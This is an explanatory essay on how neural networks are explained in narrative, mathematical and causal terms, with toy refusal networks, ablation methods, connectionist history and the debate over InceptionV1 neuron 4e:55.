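# Narrative, Formal and Causal Explanations of Neural Networks

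## Three ways to explain a neural network, and the basic terms

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps are controlled by a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights, of which large networks have billions, until the outputs are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that engineers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, after training, what the network learned and how it arrives at its outputs.

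Researchers have explained networks in ordinary language, in mathematics, and through experiments that change something inside the network. The same short sentence can express any of these three kinds of explanation. For example, developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Suppose a researcher records the values inside such a model, finds a component whose value is high when the model refuses and low when it complies, and reports that the component "detects refusal".

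Taken as a narrative explanation, the sentence gives the component a name. A narrative explanation describes in ordinary language what a part of a network does, or why the network gave an output. The term covers a family of practices, and no school or method goes by that name. Researchers may write down what the inputs that most activate a neuron have in common, draw a labelled diagram, or have a language model write the description. The evidence can be anything from a glance at ten examples to a year of experiments, and the wording "detects refusal" doesn't show which.

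A causal explanation describes how the output changes when the component's value changes. To get one, the researcher sets the component to a chosen value, runs the rest of the network, and counts how often the model refuses.

Formal explanation is mathematical, and the term covers two quite different activities. One is theory about a whole class of networks, including networks that nobody has trained yet. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whom Barez and colleagues place early in the field's history, studied which functions particular architectures can and cannot represent. Such a theorem might establish that some network of a given size can separate weapon requests from other requests, but not whether a particular trained model does so. The other activity is proof about one trained network, starting from its actual weights. For the refusal component, a proof might establish that raising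 the component's value by 1 raises the score for refusing by at least some stated amount on every prompt in a specified set, including prompts that nobody has run through the network.

### The parts of a network

A neuron is the smallest unit of a neural network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, and its activation is the list of its neurons' activations. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers also study directions, which are fixed combinations of a layer's activations. The component in the refusal example could be either a neuron or a direction.

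The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. That running list is the residual stream, written h below. Each layer adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads. Each head gives the text positions available to it weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to carry information from those positions to the current one. MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is the initial encoding of the text plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. An experimenter can therefore remove one head's contribution without changing the other terms already in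 the sum.

At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the odds between their tokens. If the logit for "Sorry" exceeds the logit for "Sure" by 2, then "Sorry" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Researchers often report this logit difference because it isolates the choice between two answers from anything that raises or lowers both logits equally.

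### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) describes them as association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Statistics alone cannot answer a question about intervention, because different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics.

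*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how far interpretability claims go beyond their evidence, illustrates the levels with refusal. At the level of association, a researcher records an activation h on many prompts and finds that it predicts refusal, meaning that the probability of refusal given h differs from the overall probability. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that causes both h and the refusal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a worrying version of the same problem. A model's refusals might depend on a concept of toxicity, or only on something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. In the second case, the model would be much less likely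 to behave well on new text.

Intervention has its own notation. The expression do(h = value) means that the experimenter sets h to that value and leaves the rest of the computation intact. Compare two quantities:

p(refusal | h = value)

p(refusal | do(h = value))

To estimate the upper quantity, a researcher selects runs in which h happened to take the value, so other features of those runs can also affect the estimate. To estimate the lower one, the researcher sets h to that value in runs of every kind. If this changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues make no stronger claim. The result does not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusals, and it does not guarantee that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to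 get around a model's refusals.

A counterfactual question is about a single past run. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, we can ask what change to the activation would have produced a refusal. The answer holds for that run, but applying it to other prompts requires a further model of how the network's parts interact.

Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart in a network than in medicine. In Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual means inferring the background conditions of the observed case, changing one variable, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping an activation performs only the change, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really interventional. One objection is that a network's run is deterministic apart from the random choice of output words, and that an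 experimenter can hold the prompt and the weights exactly fixed. The objection looks right for a narrow statement such as "with this number at 4, the model would have refused this prompt". It is weaker for "the model refused because the request was harmful", which is about a concept, because nobody has specified what else should stay fixed when a concept changes.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers by the same authors, 53.5% of the claims used language that could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The share was 47% when conventional phrases were coded more leniently. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately, so the results support an estimate of roughly half, not a more precise figure.

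### Two units that track the same thing

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why the levels matter. It reads a request and either refuses or complies. Two hidden units, A and B, both respond to harmful requests:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | 3 | 1 |
| Activation of B | 5 | 1 |

The output is the logit difference d between refusing and complying:

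d = 2A + 0B − 4

The network refuses when d is above zero. A harmful request gives d = 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the network refuses. A harmless request gives d = 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, so it complies.

To an observer the units are equally good. Each correlates perfectly with refusal, and a simple threshold on either one predicts the output every time. If anything B looks like the better detector, because its two values lie further apart. Now intervene on a harmful request. Under do(A = 0), d falls to −4 and the refusal disappears. Under do(B = 0), d stays at 2. B carries the information and the output makes no use of it. (B might feed some other output, say the politeness of the reply.)

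Preferring the unit with the cleanest response can mislead researchers. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites several studies of artificial networks in which the sharpness of single units' responses mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

This network also allows a one-line proof. B's outgoing weight is zero, so no value of B can change d. Ablation showed this for only one value of B on one request.

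If the network refused whenever *either* unit was high, removing only A or only B would change nothing, but removing both would end refusals. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role. The experiment also doesn't settle what to call A, because A might track harm or the decision to refuse, and in this network the two always occur together.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in three open chat models. Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request, so counting refusals would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the researchers took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The models normally answer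 no. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed them towards yes, while adding the refusal direction still left them answering no. This intervention showed that it would be wrong to label the harmfulness direction a "refusal detector".

Refusal may not correspond to a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that the directions differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals over a missing capability or an unclear request. Adding any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but ablation shows that several refusal components remain. This is an example of the limit Joshi and colleagues describe, because a direction can control refusal without fully explaining it.

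### Zero, mean and resampling

Ablation removes a component's contribution, but a network has no blank value that means "absent". The experimenter has to write in some number. Zero ablation writes zero. Mean ablation writes the component's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation writes the value that the component took on a different input. (Copying activations between runs is also the basis of activation patching, which a later section takes up with the question of where a model keeps a fact.)

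The choice matters in the toy network too. Suppose the constant −4 comes from a third unit, C, which has an activation of 2 on every request and an outgoing weight of −2. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the logit difference d comes out as follows:

| Intervention | d, harmful request | d, harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 |
| A set to zero | −4 | −4 |
| A set to its mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
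| A taken from the other request | −2 | 2 |
| B replaced in any of the three ways | 2 | −2 |
| C set to zero | 6 | 2 |
| C set to its mean, or taken from the other request | 2 | −2 |

Mueller and colleagues define a component's effect as the output measure on the normal run minus the same measure under the intervention. For unit A on the same harmful request, the effect is 6 with zero ablation, 2 with mean ablation and 4 with resampling. The effect depends on the replacement value, so saying that A has an effect of 6 means little without naming that value.

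C shows a different problem. It has the same value on every request, so it carries no information about harm, but setting it to zero makes the network refuse everything, which could lead a researcher to call it a harm detector. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the mean and resampling because they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Setting a component to zero can also put the network in conditions that no real input produces, as it does with A, which is never 0 on any request. Replacing A with its mean, 2, has the same problem, since A is never 2 either.

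In language models, the choice of replacement value can make a very large difference. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests small sets of components by keeping only those and replacing everything else. The model's prediction stays the same in 33% of cases when the other components are replaced with zero, and in 3% when they are replaced with resampled values. The 33% figure is less informative because some of the deleted components had been lowering the predicted token's logit. Zeroing them can therefore raise that logit above its value in the intact model.

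### Why this is easier than in a brain

Neuroscientists ask the same causal questions under much worse conditions. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to silence neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Firing at the target fell by only about 25%. Roughly 300 micrometres away, 214 single neurons and small clusters changed their responses to images, and 57.5% of these responded more strongly, or more strongly to some images and more weakly to others. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes two problems with permanent lesions. A lesion can also damage connected regions, and if the animal recovers, the lost area may never have mattered or another area may have taken over its job.

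In an artificial network, do(h = 0) sets h to exactly zero and changes nothing else directly. Later layers change as a result, but the experimenter can record them all, freeze any of them at its old value, and rerun the original input on an undamaged copy. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021): researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs without noise, see every connection and its strength, and study the same network in every laboratory. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that experiments are quick, need few resources, and are as precise as the computer's arithmetic.

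Good access to a network's internals has not made networks easy to explain. Lindsay observes that complex systems of this kind are "easy to find stories in", and that when a network is fully recorded, researchers can no longer blame gaps in a story on unmeasured inputs. Lindsay's remedy is to derive a prediction from the story and run an experiment that could contradict it. Such an experiment is often infeasible in a brain but may take only an afternoon in a network, so researchers have little excuse for leaving a story untested.

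## Separate histories of descriptive and mathematical explanation

For decades before such experiments became routine, some researchers examined the insides of trained networks to see what each one had learned, and named what they found. Others proved theorems about networks in general, to establish which functions a given design could represent and when success on training examples would carry over to new ones. Neither group's results did much to answer the other's questions, and the two practices developed largely separately.

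### Reading hidden units in the 1980s

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, learned to train networks with hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. They then had to examine the trained networks to find out what each hidden unit did.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output every person who fitted. For Colin and "aunt", it had to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts. The trees contain 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three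 in the other.

Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode any similarities between people. The 24 person units fed only six hidden units, and Hinton drew the connecting weights as a diagram and inferred each hidden unit's role from it. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. No unit tracked sex. Hinton's explanation was that a relationship word such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, so knowing the sex of the person in the question does not help.

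These readings rest on better evidence than most. Only one person unit is on at a time, so when the question is about Colin, unit 6 receives only the weight from Colin plus a constant. The diagram therefore shows exactly which people each unit responds to. It doesn't show what later layers do with the response, and Hinton didn't change any unit's value to find out. Unit 6 could in principle have been like unit B in the toy refusal network, which carried information that the output ignored. This is unlikely because Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2% after every update. Over 1,500 updates, a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would have faded to about 5% of its starting size.

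Hinton also had a way to avoid vague labels. A researcher can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that the unit means "old". The unit then stands for a division of the people into two sets, and anyone can check the list.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, found far fewer units with clear roles. Their network, NETtalk, took in seven letters of text at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. One of its 80 hidden units responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear roles, but most took part in several regularities at once. They therefore studied the layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped the lists into a hierarchy by distance. The main division separated all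 the vowel pairings from all the consonant pairings. Three networks trained from different random starts had completely different weights but produced the same hierarchy, apart from some details.

This result shows which letters and sounds the trained hidden layer represents as similar, but not which of those similarities the output depends on. The hidden layer may also have simply mirrored the output code, which described vowels and consonants largely by different features. A companion analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, makes this explanation less likely. It also found that the main division was between vowels and consonants, but for vowels it found something like a model of vowel height and place of articulation, although the input contained no articulatory features. Researchers were still using this kind of statistical analysis in the next decade,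 when *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) applied four such methods to a newer model.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg did intervene on NETtalk by adding random noise to all its weights. Noise of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, even though the weights averaged only 0.8 in size. The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite this work among the indiscriminate ablations of early connectionism, which showed that a network's performance declines gradually under damage. Because the noise changed every weight at once, it could not test what the vowel unit did, which would have required changing that unit alone.

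### Pictures of image networks in the 2010s

By the 2010s the networks were much larger and most of the prominent ones classified images. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, the dominant way to explain them was a heat map of the important pixels. If S is the network's score for "dog" and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the simplest heat map plots

importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

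The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. It is precise, but people easily read too much into it. If an ear is so plainly visible that the score has levelled off, the gradient at the ear can be close to zero, even though painting over the ear would lower the score. A map of these gradients also covers only one image at a time and leaves out the hidden layers.

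In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an artificial image step by step to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as it can. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and colleagues used such images to sort the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, into families such as those for lines, curves and colour contrasts. Kästner and Crook warn that visualisation leaves many choices to the researcher, and that anyone who relies on it too heavily risks finding what they expected.

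Heat maps drew heavier criticism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, which therefore could not explain what the network had learned.

### Theorems about whole classes of networks

Hinton knew that the family-tree study lacked a mathematical explanation. He wrote that claiming 100 facts implicitly contain the right way to generalise to the other four would require a general theory of how to generalise from examples. He knew of no such theory, so he could only show sensible results in particular domains.

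The best-known theorem of the following years answered a different question. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published versions of the universal approximation theorem. Let σ be an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, like the one in Hinton's units and NETtalk's. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and let ε be any positive number, however small. Then there are a number of hidden units N and weights vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

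|f(x) − Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K

where the sum runs over the N hidden units. The question was whether some continuous functions lie beyond the reach of every network with one hidden layer, however large, and the answer is no. The theorem gives no practical value for N and no assurance that training will find the weights.

Statistical learning theory comes closer to what Hinton asked for. Suppose that training must choose one network from a finite collection H, using m examples drawn independently from the same source as the future ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

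|error on new examples − error on training examples| ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

This simple bound guarantees little for NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each of the standard network's 18,629 weights needed only about four bits of precision. That makes 2 to the power 74,516 possible networks, so ln|H| is about 51,650. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the two error rates differ by at most 10 percentage points would require about 2.6 million independent letters. With fewer than about 26,000 letters, the right-hand side is above 1, and the bound rules nothing out because error rates never differ by more than 1. A list of 1,000 common words has fewer letters than that. Yet a NETtalk network trained on 1,024 words of a child's speech got 78% of the sounds right in the next 439 words.

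Sharper bounds exist, but large networks pose a problem for any bound that covers every network of a given design. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep networks memorised random labels for huge sets of examples. If a design can fit random labels perfectly, its capacity alone cannot explain why a network of that design does well on new photographs after training on real labels.

A third line of theory lets the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, each weight then moves so little during training that the network's output changes as a linear function of the weight changes. Training turns into kernel regression, an older statistical method whose solution can be written as a formula. This answers the question of which function training will arrive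 at. But the hidden units stay essentially as they were at their random start, so in this limit no unit ever comes to track a branch of a family. The theory becomes solvable by removing exactly what Hinton's diagram recorded. (Other scalings let the hidden units learn, and are harder to solve.)

### Objections from each side

The best-known criticism of the descriptive work is the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton observed that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. It could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or only that someone can produce a plausible account afterwards. Lipton warned that this last kind of account may mislead. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos later made a related demand that explanations be falsifiable.

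The charge is fair for much of the work, but not all of it. Hinton's claim about unit 6 comes with a list of people and would be false if the list were different. The claim that "the network is looking at the dog", when based on a heat map, is much harder to refute.

Theorems drew the opposite complaint, that they hold for every network in a class and so reveal little about any particular one. The universal approximation theorem applies to NETtalk's design both before and after training, so it cannot explain why one hidden unit came to respond only to vowels. Kästner and Crook write more generally that the object of interest is the structure a network learns, not the architecture that programmers specify beforehand. Millière and Buckner go further, arguing that even a complete description of a trained language model as one enormous function would be useless for explaining what the model does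 in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for treating statements such as "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next token" as if they settled how a model works.

That objection succeeds against a formula alone, but it is weaker against a proof that shows which parts of the formula matter. Mathematicians can also prove things about a single trained network, as they later did for small networks that find the largest number in a list.

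### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about circuits in an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from heat maps. The approach was new in computer vision, but when the series moved to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been doing similar work for years. They had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in networks since at least 2016, and in 2018 they held the first workshop on the subject, BlackBoxNLP. They were already linking behaviour to neurons, layers and attention heads, and arguing about correlation and causation.

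The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. Many believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it. When they began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. The boundary between the communities made little technical sense. For example, one popular guide classified activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited for the technique.

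Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the word. The last column below applies each sense to Hinton's family-tree study.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Hinton's study |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between input and output | No: Hinton changed nothing inside the network |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals, including its activations or weights | Yes |
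| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

Induction heads illustrate the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" with the help of attention heads that find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came next. An account of how these heads cause the prediction is mechanistic in this sense. A study that only compares inputs with outputs, or only correlates activations with inputs, is not. Some researchers would require the complete causal path from input to output. The induction head account does not meet that stricter definition, because it omits how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Few researchers follow even the looser causal definition,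 so the word "mechanistic" in a title is poor evidence that anyone tested a causal claim.

### Whether a network has causes inside it

The causal definition assumes that a network contains causes, which the philosopher Stefan Buijsman denies. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that training fits a mathematical function to data, and that the trained system is software, an abstract specification that any number of machines can run. Electrical events on a chip do cause one another, but they belong to the machine doing the calculation. On this view, an activation of 3 does not cause a refusal, just as the number 3 does not cause 3 + 4 to equal 7.

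Buijsman wants to keep the experiments, since it is still true that the output would have been different if the activation had been different. Under the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention, the experimenter must set a variable, cut it off from whatever normally determines it, and influence the outcome only through that variable. The intervention must also be independent of anything that affects the outcome by another route. Buijsman finds that a change to a network can meet all of these conditions if they are stated in terms of dependence rather than cause.

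Mathematical explanations lack the direction that causal ones have, because equations can be solved either way. In the toy refusal network, where d = 2A − 4, one can work out A from d as easily as d from A. Standard tools can even start from a desired output and compute the smallest change of input that would produce it. The equations therefore don't show why the input should explain the output and not the reverse. Buijsman answers that any machine running the program has to compute the earlier values first. That is a reasonable answer, but it bases the direction of explanation on causes in the computer after Buijsman has denied that the network has any.

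Buijsman's case is stronger for explanations that don't involve a sequence of events. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. A theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues shows that, outside special cases, the test must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are skewed for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher average estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher average estimates than carriers of the other. The theorem completely explains why an engineer's every attempt to fix one fault brings out another, and no experiment on the network's internals would improve that explanation.

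Millière and Buckner defend causal claims about networks with a definition under which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. By that standard, unit A in the toy network causes refusals and unit B does not, regardless of what software is made of. Kästner and Crook recommend studying a complex network as a biologist studies an organism, by breaking its behaviour into functions, locating them and manipulating the parts. Their main example is a group of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, which spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. After working out how the group operated, a member of Olah's team built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. A badly wrong account would probably not have produced a working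 copy, although two different mechanisms can produce similar responses.

Buijsman and the interventionists would predict the same result for any of these experiments. They disagree about how to classify that result, which an experimenter doesn't have to settle.

Christopher Grimsley's objection, if it were right, would matter more in practice. *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because nobody can intervene on the networks surgically. They have too many connected nodes for anyone to disentangle the value of one from the values of the rest. Grimsley's example is attention weights, which many researchers had taken as a measure of which words mattered. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that a network could give a film review the same score whether its attention fell on "waste" or on "was". Grimsley agrees that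 attention is therefore not an explanation, but adds that the test was flawed because nobody could surgically control the rest of the network.

An experimenter can overwrite one node's value and change nothing else directly, as Woodward's conditions require, so the objection's premise is mistaken. The objection is still right about scale, because a researcher may know the exact effect of each of a million single changes without understanding how the parts work together. Grimsley thinks non-causal explanations are more promising, but concedes that none yet works. For instance, a mathematical account of an image classifier would still have to connect the classifier's arithmetic to the real difference between strawberries and bananas.

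Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, proposes one way to fill that gap. Topology studies features that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or holes in a shape, and Rabiza also treats patterns of connection in a network as topological. Large networks may not divide neatly into parts, so Rabiza looks for explanations in these overall features. Rabiza follows the philosopher Daniel Kostić in requiring an explanation to name a topological property and an empirical fact, show that the fact would have been different had the property been different, and answer the question someone asked.

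The clearest example comes from a 2014 essay by Olah, in which a network classifies single numbers. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of two intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. The activation of a single S-shaped hidden unit only rises, or only falls, as the input increases, so a threshold on it divides the number line at one point. One dividing point can't separate the classes, because B lies on both sides of A. Two hidden units can separate them if one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, since the inputs in A are then those that switch on the first unit but not the second.

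This is a proof, and it explains why every one-unit network fails. But Rabiza draws too much from it. The proof shows that a two-unit network could classify the data accurately, whereas Rabiza writes that it would. Training might still miss the right weights. One unit is also enough for two classes in a plane whenever a straight line divides them, so the general rule Rabiza suggests, that data in n dimensions need n + 1 hidden units, is false as stated.

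Rabiza acknowledges that the evidence for larger networks is mostly correlational, and therefore calls many of the cases candidate explanations. In one, a topological summary of a network's activity predicted its test accuracy to within 4.6 to 8.45%, but nobody altered the topology to test whether accuracy would change. Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson did intervene, after noticing that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors at every angle. When they fixed the filters of a digit-reading network in an ideal loop, it recognised digits from a different collection substantially better than networks with random or freely learned filters. Their evidence for a non-causal explanation thus came from changing part of the network.

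## One neuron for cats and cars: explaining from examples

The most common way to explain a neuron in words is to name it after the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of images through the network, sorts them by the neuron's activation, and looks for what the top few have in common. The most famous neuron named this way is 4e:55, unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve detectors a member of Olah's team rebuilt by hand. Researchers long cited it as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to describe it that way, announced that it detects V shapes.

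### Why the neuron looked like a mixture

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that the neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They used photographs and feature visualisation, which produced artificial images with a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything that cats and cars share, and called such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

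In the same article, they tested curve detectors more rigorously. They showed those neurons drawn curves, and they rotated photographs to check that each detector stopped responding as the next one started. They also examined the weights leading into the detectors and looked at which later neurons used the output. For 4e:55, the equivalent of the drawn curves would have been a bare V on a plain background, with no whiskers or headlights.

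Olah and colleagues also had a theory of why a network would mix concepts. In an earlier layer, 4c, they found a neuron that detects cars by their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, and thought that it lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons. Suppose that feature j has strength xⱼ and a direction vⱼ of length 1, and that the layer's activations are the sum

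a = Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ

A later layer can read off feature i by taking the product of a with vᵢ:

vᵢ·a = xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summing over every j other than i

The second term is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer of n neurons has room for only n such directions. Exponentially many fit if they only need to be almost perpendicular. If the dot product of the dog and car directions is 0.1, a car of strength 1 adds 0.1 to the dog reading, which later neurons can filter out. The arrangement works best when cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

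If networks do this widely, naming neurons one at a time is a poor way to explain them. If two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls polysemantic neurons a significant barrier to the original work on that network. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping to find directions with one meaning each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

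### The case for a V

Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented the new interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of opening the familiar grid of cat and car images and, for the first time, spending a few seconds wondering what single thing they might all show. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

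Other images supported the idea. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate it too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

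The pool table and the train are the best evidence here, because nobody would predict them from the label "cats and cars". They would be stronger evidence if Cammarata had named them before looking at the neuron's responses, since anyone who searches a large collection for pointed things that activate a neuron will probably find some. Photographs also differ in many ways at once. A dobermann's face differs from a cat's in fur, eyes and colouring as well as outline. Editing a photograph of a cat to round off its outline, while changing nothing else, would isolate the effect of shape.

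All of these tests change the picture and record the activation of 4e:55, so they provide evidence about what activates the neuron but not about how it affects the output. Feature visualisation has the same limit. Olah and colleagues rightly said that it establishes a causal link, because the program adds everything in the image to raise the activation, but this link is only the image's effect on the neuron. To learn what effects the neuron itself has, somebody has to intervene on it by setting 4e:55 to a new value and observing the later layers.

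The V doesn't clearly explain the cat legs. IBTimes UK and Head Topics both use it to explain the faces and the car fronts, but neither mentions the legs. Two legs can form a V, but so can many other things, and a looser label predicts less. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. The two readings now differ mainly over whether the grouping is arbitrary.

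Cammarata thinks that neurons like this seldom combine unrelated patterns, and proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition to explain them. A neuron first learns to detect one pattern, then picks up related ones during training. One language-model neuron began with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", encoded text in web addresses, and some Bengali. These seemed unrelated until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Cammarata also counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If this is right, the car signal that Olah's team traced into dog neurons may have gone there because a car and a dog can face the same way.

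*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) had already raised a similar possibility for language. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may seem to combine two concepts when it is only responding to the word "bank".

### What top examples leave out

The neuron's history illustrates a complaint that Morcos and Leavitt made in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). A striking picture makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers then tend to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron and that the neuron handles some well-defined part of the task. Morcos and Leavitt wanted them to test both assumptions. They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A program searching for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square,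 which looks nothing like the noise that activates it in practice.

The problem with real examples is that the top ten of a million images make up only 0.001% of the neuron's behaviour. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, addressed this by classifying images from every level of activation, and concluded that any second function of the curve neurons must be rare.

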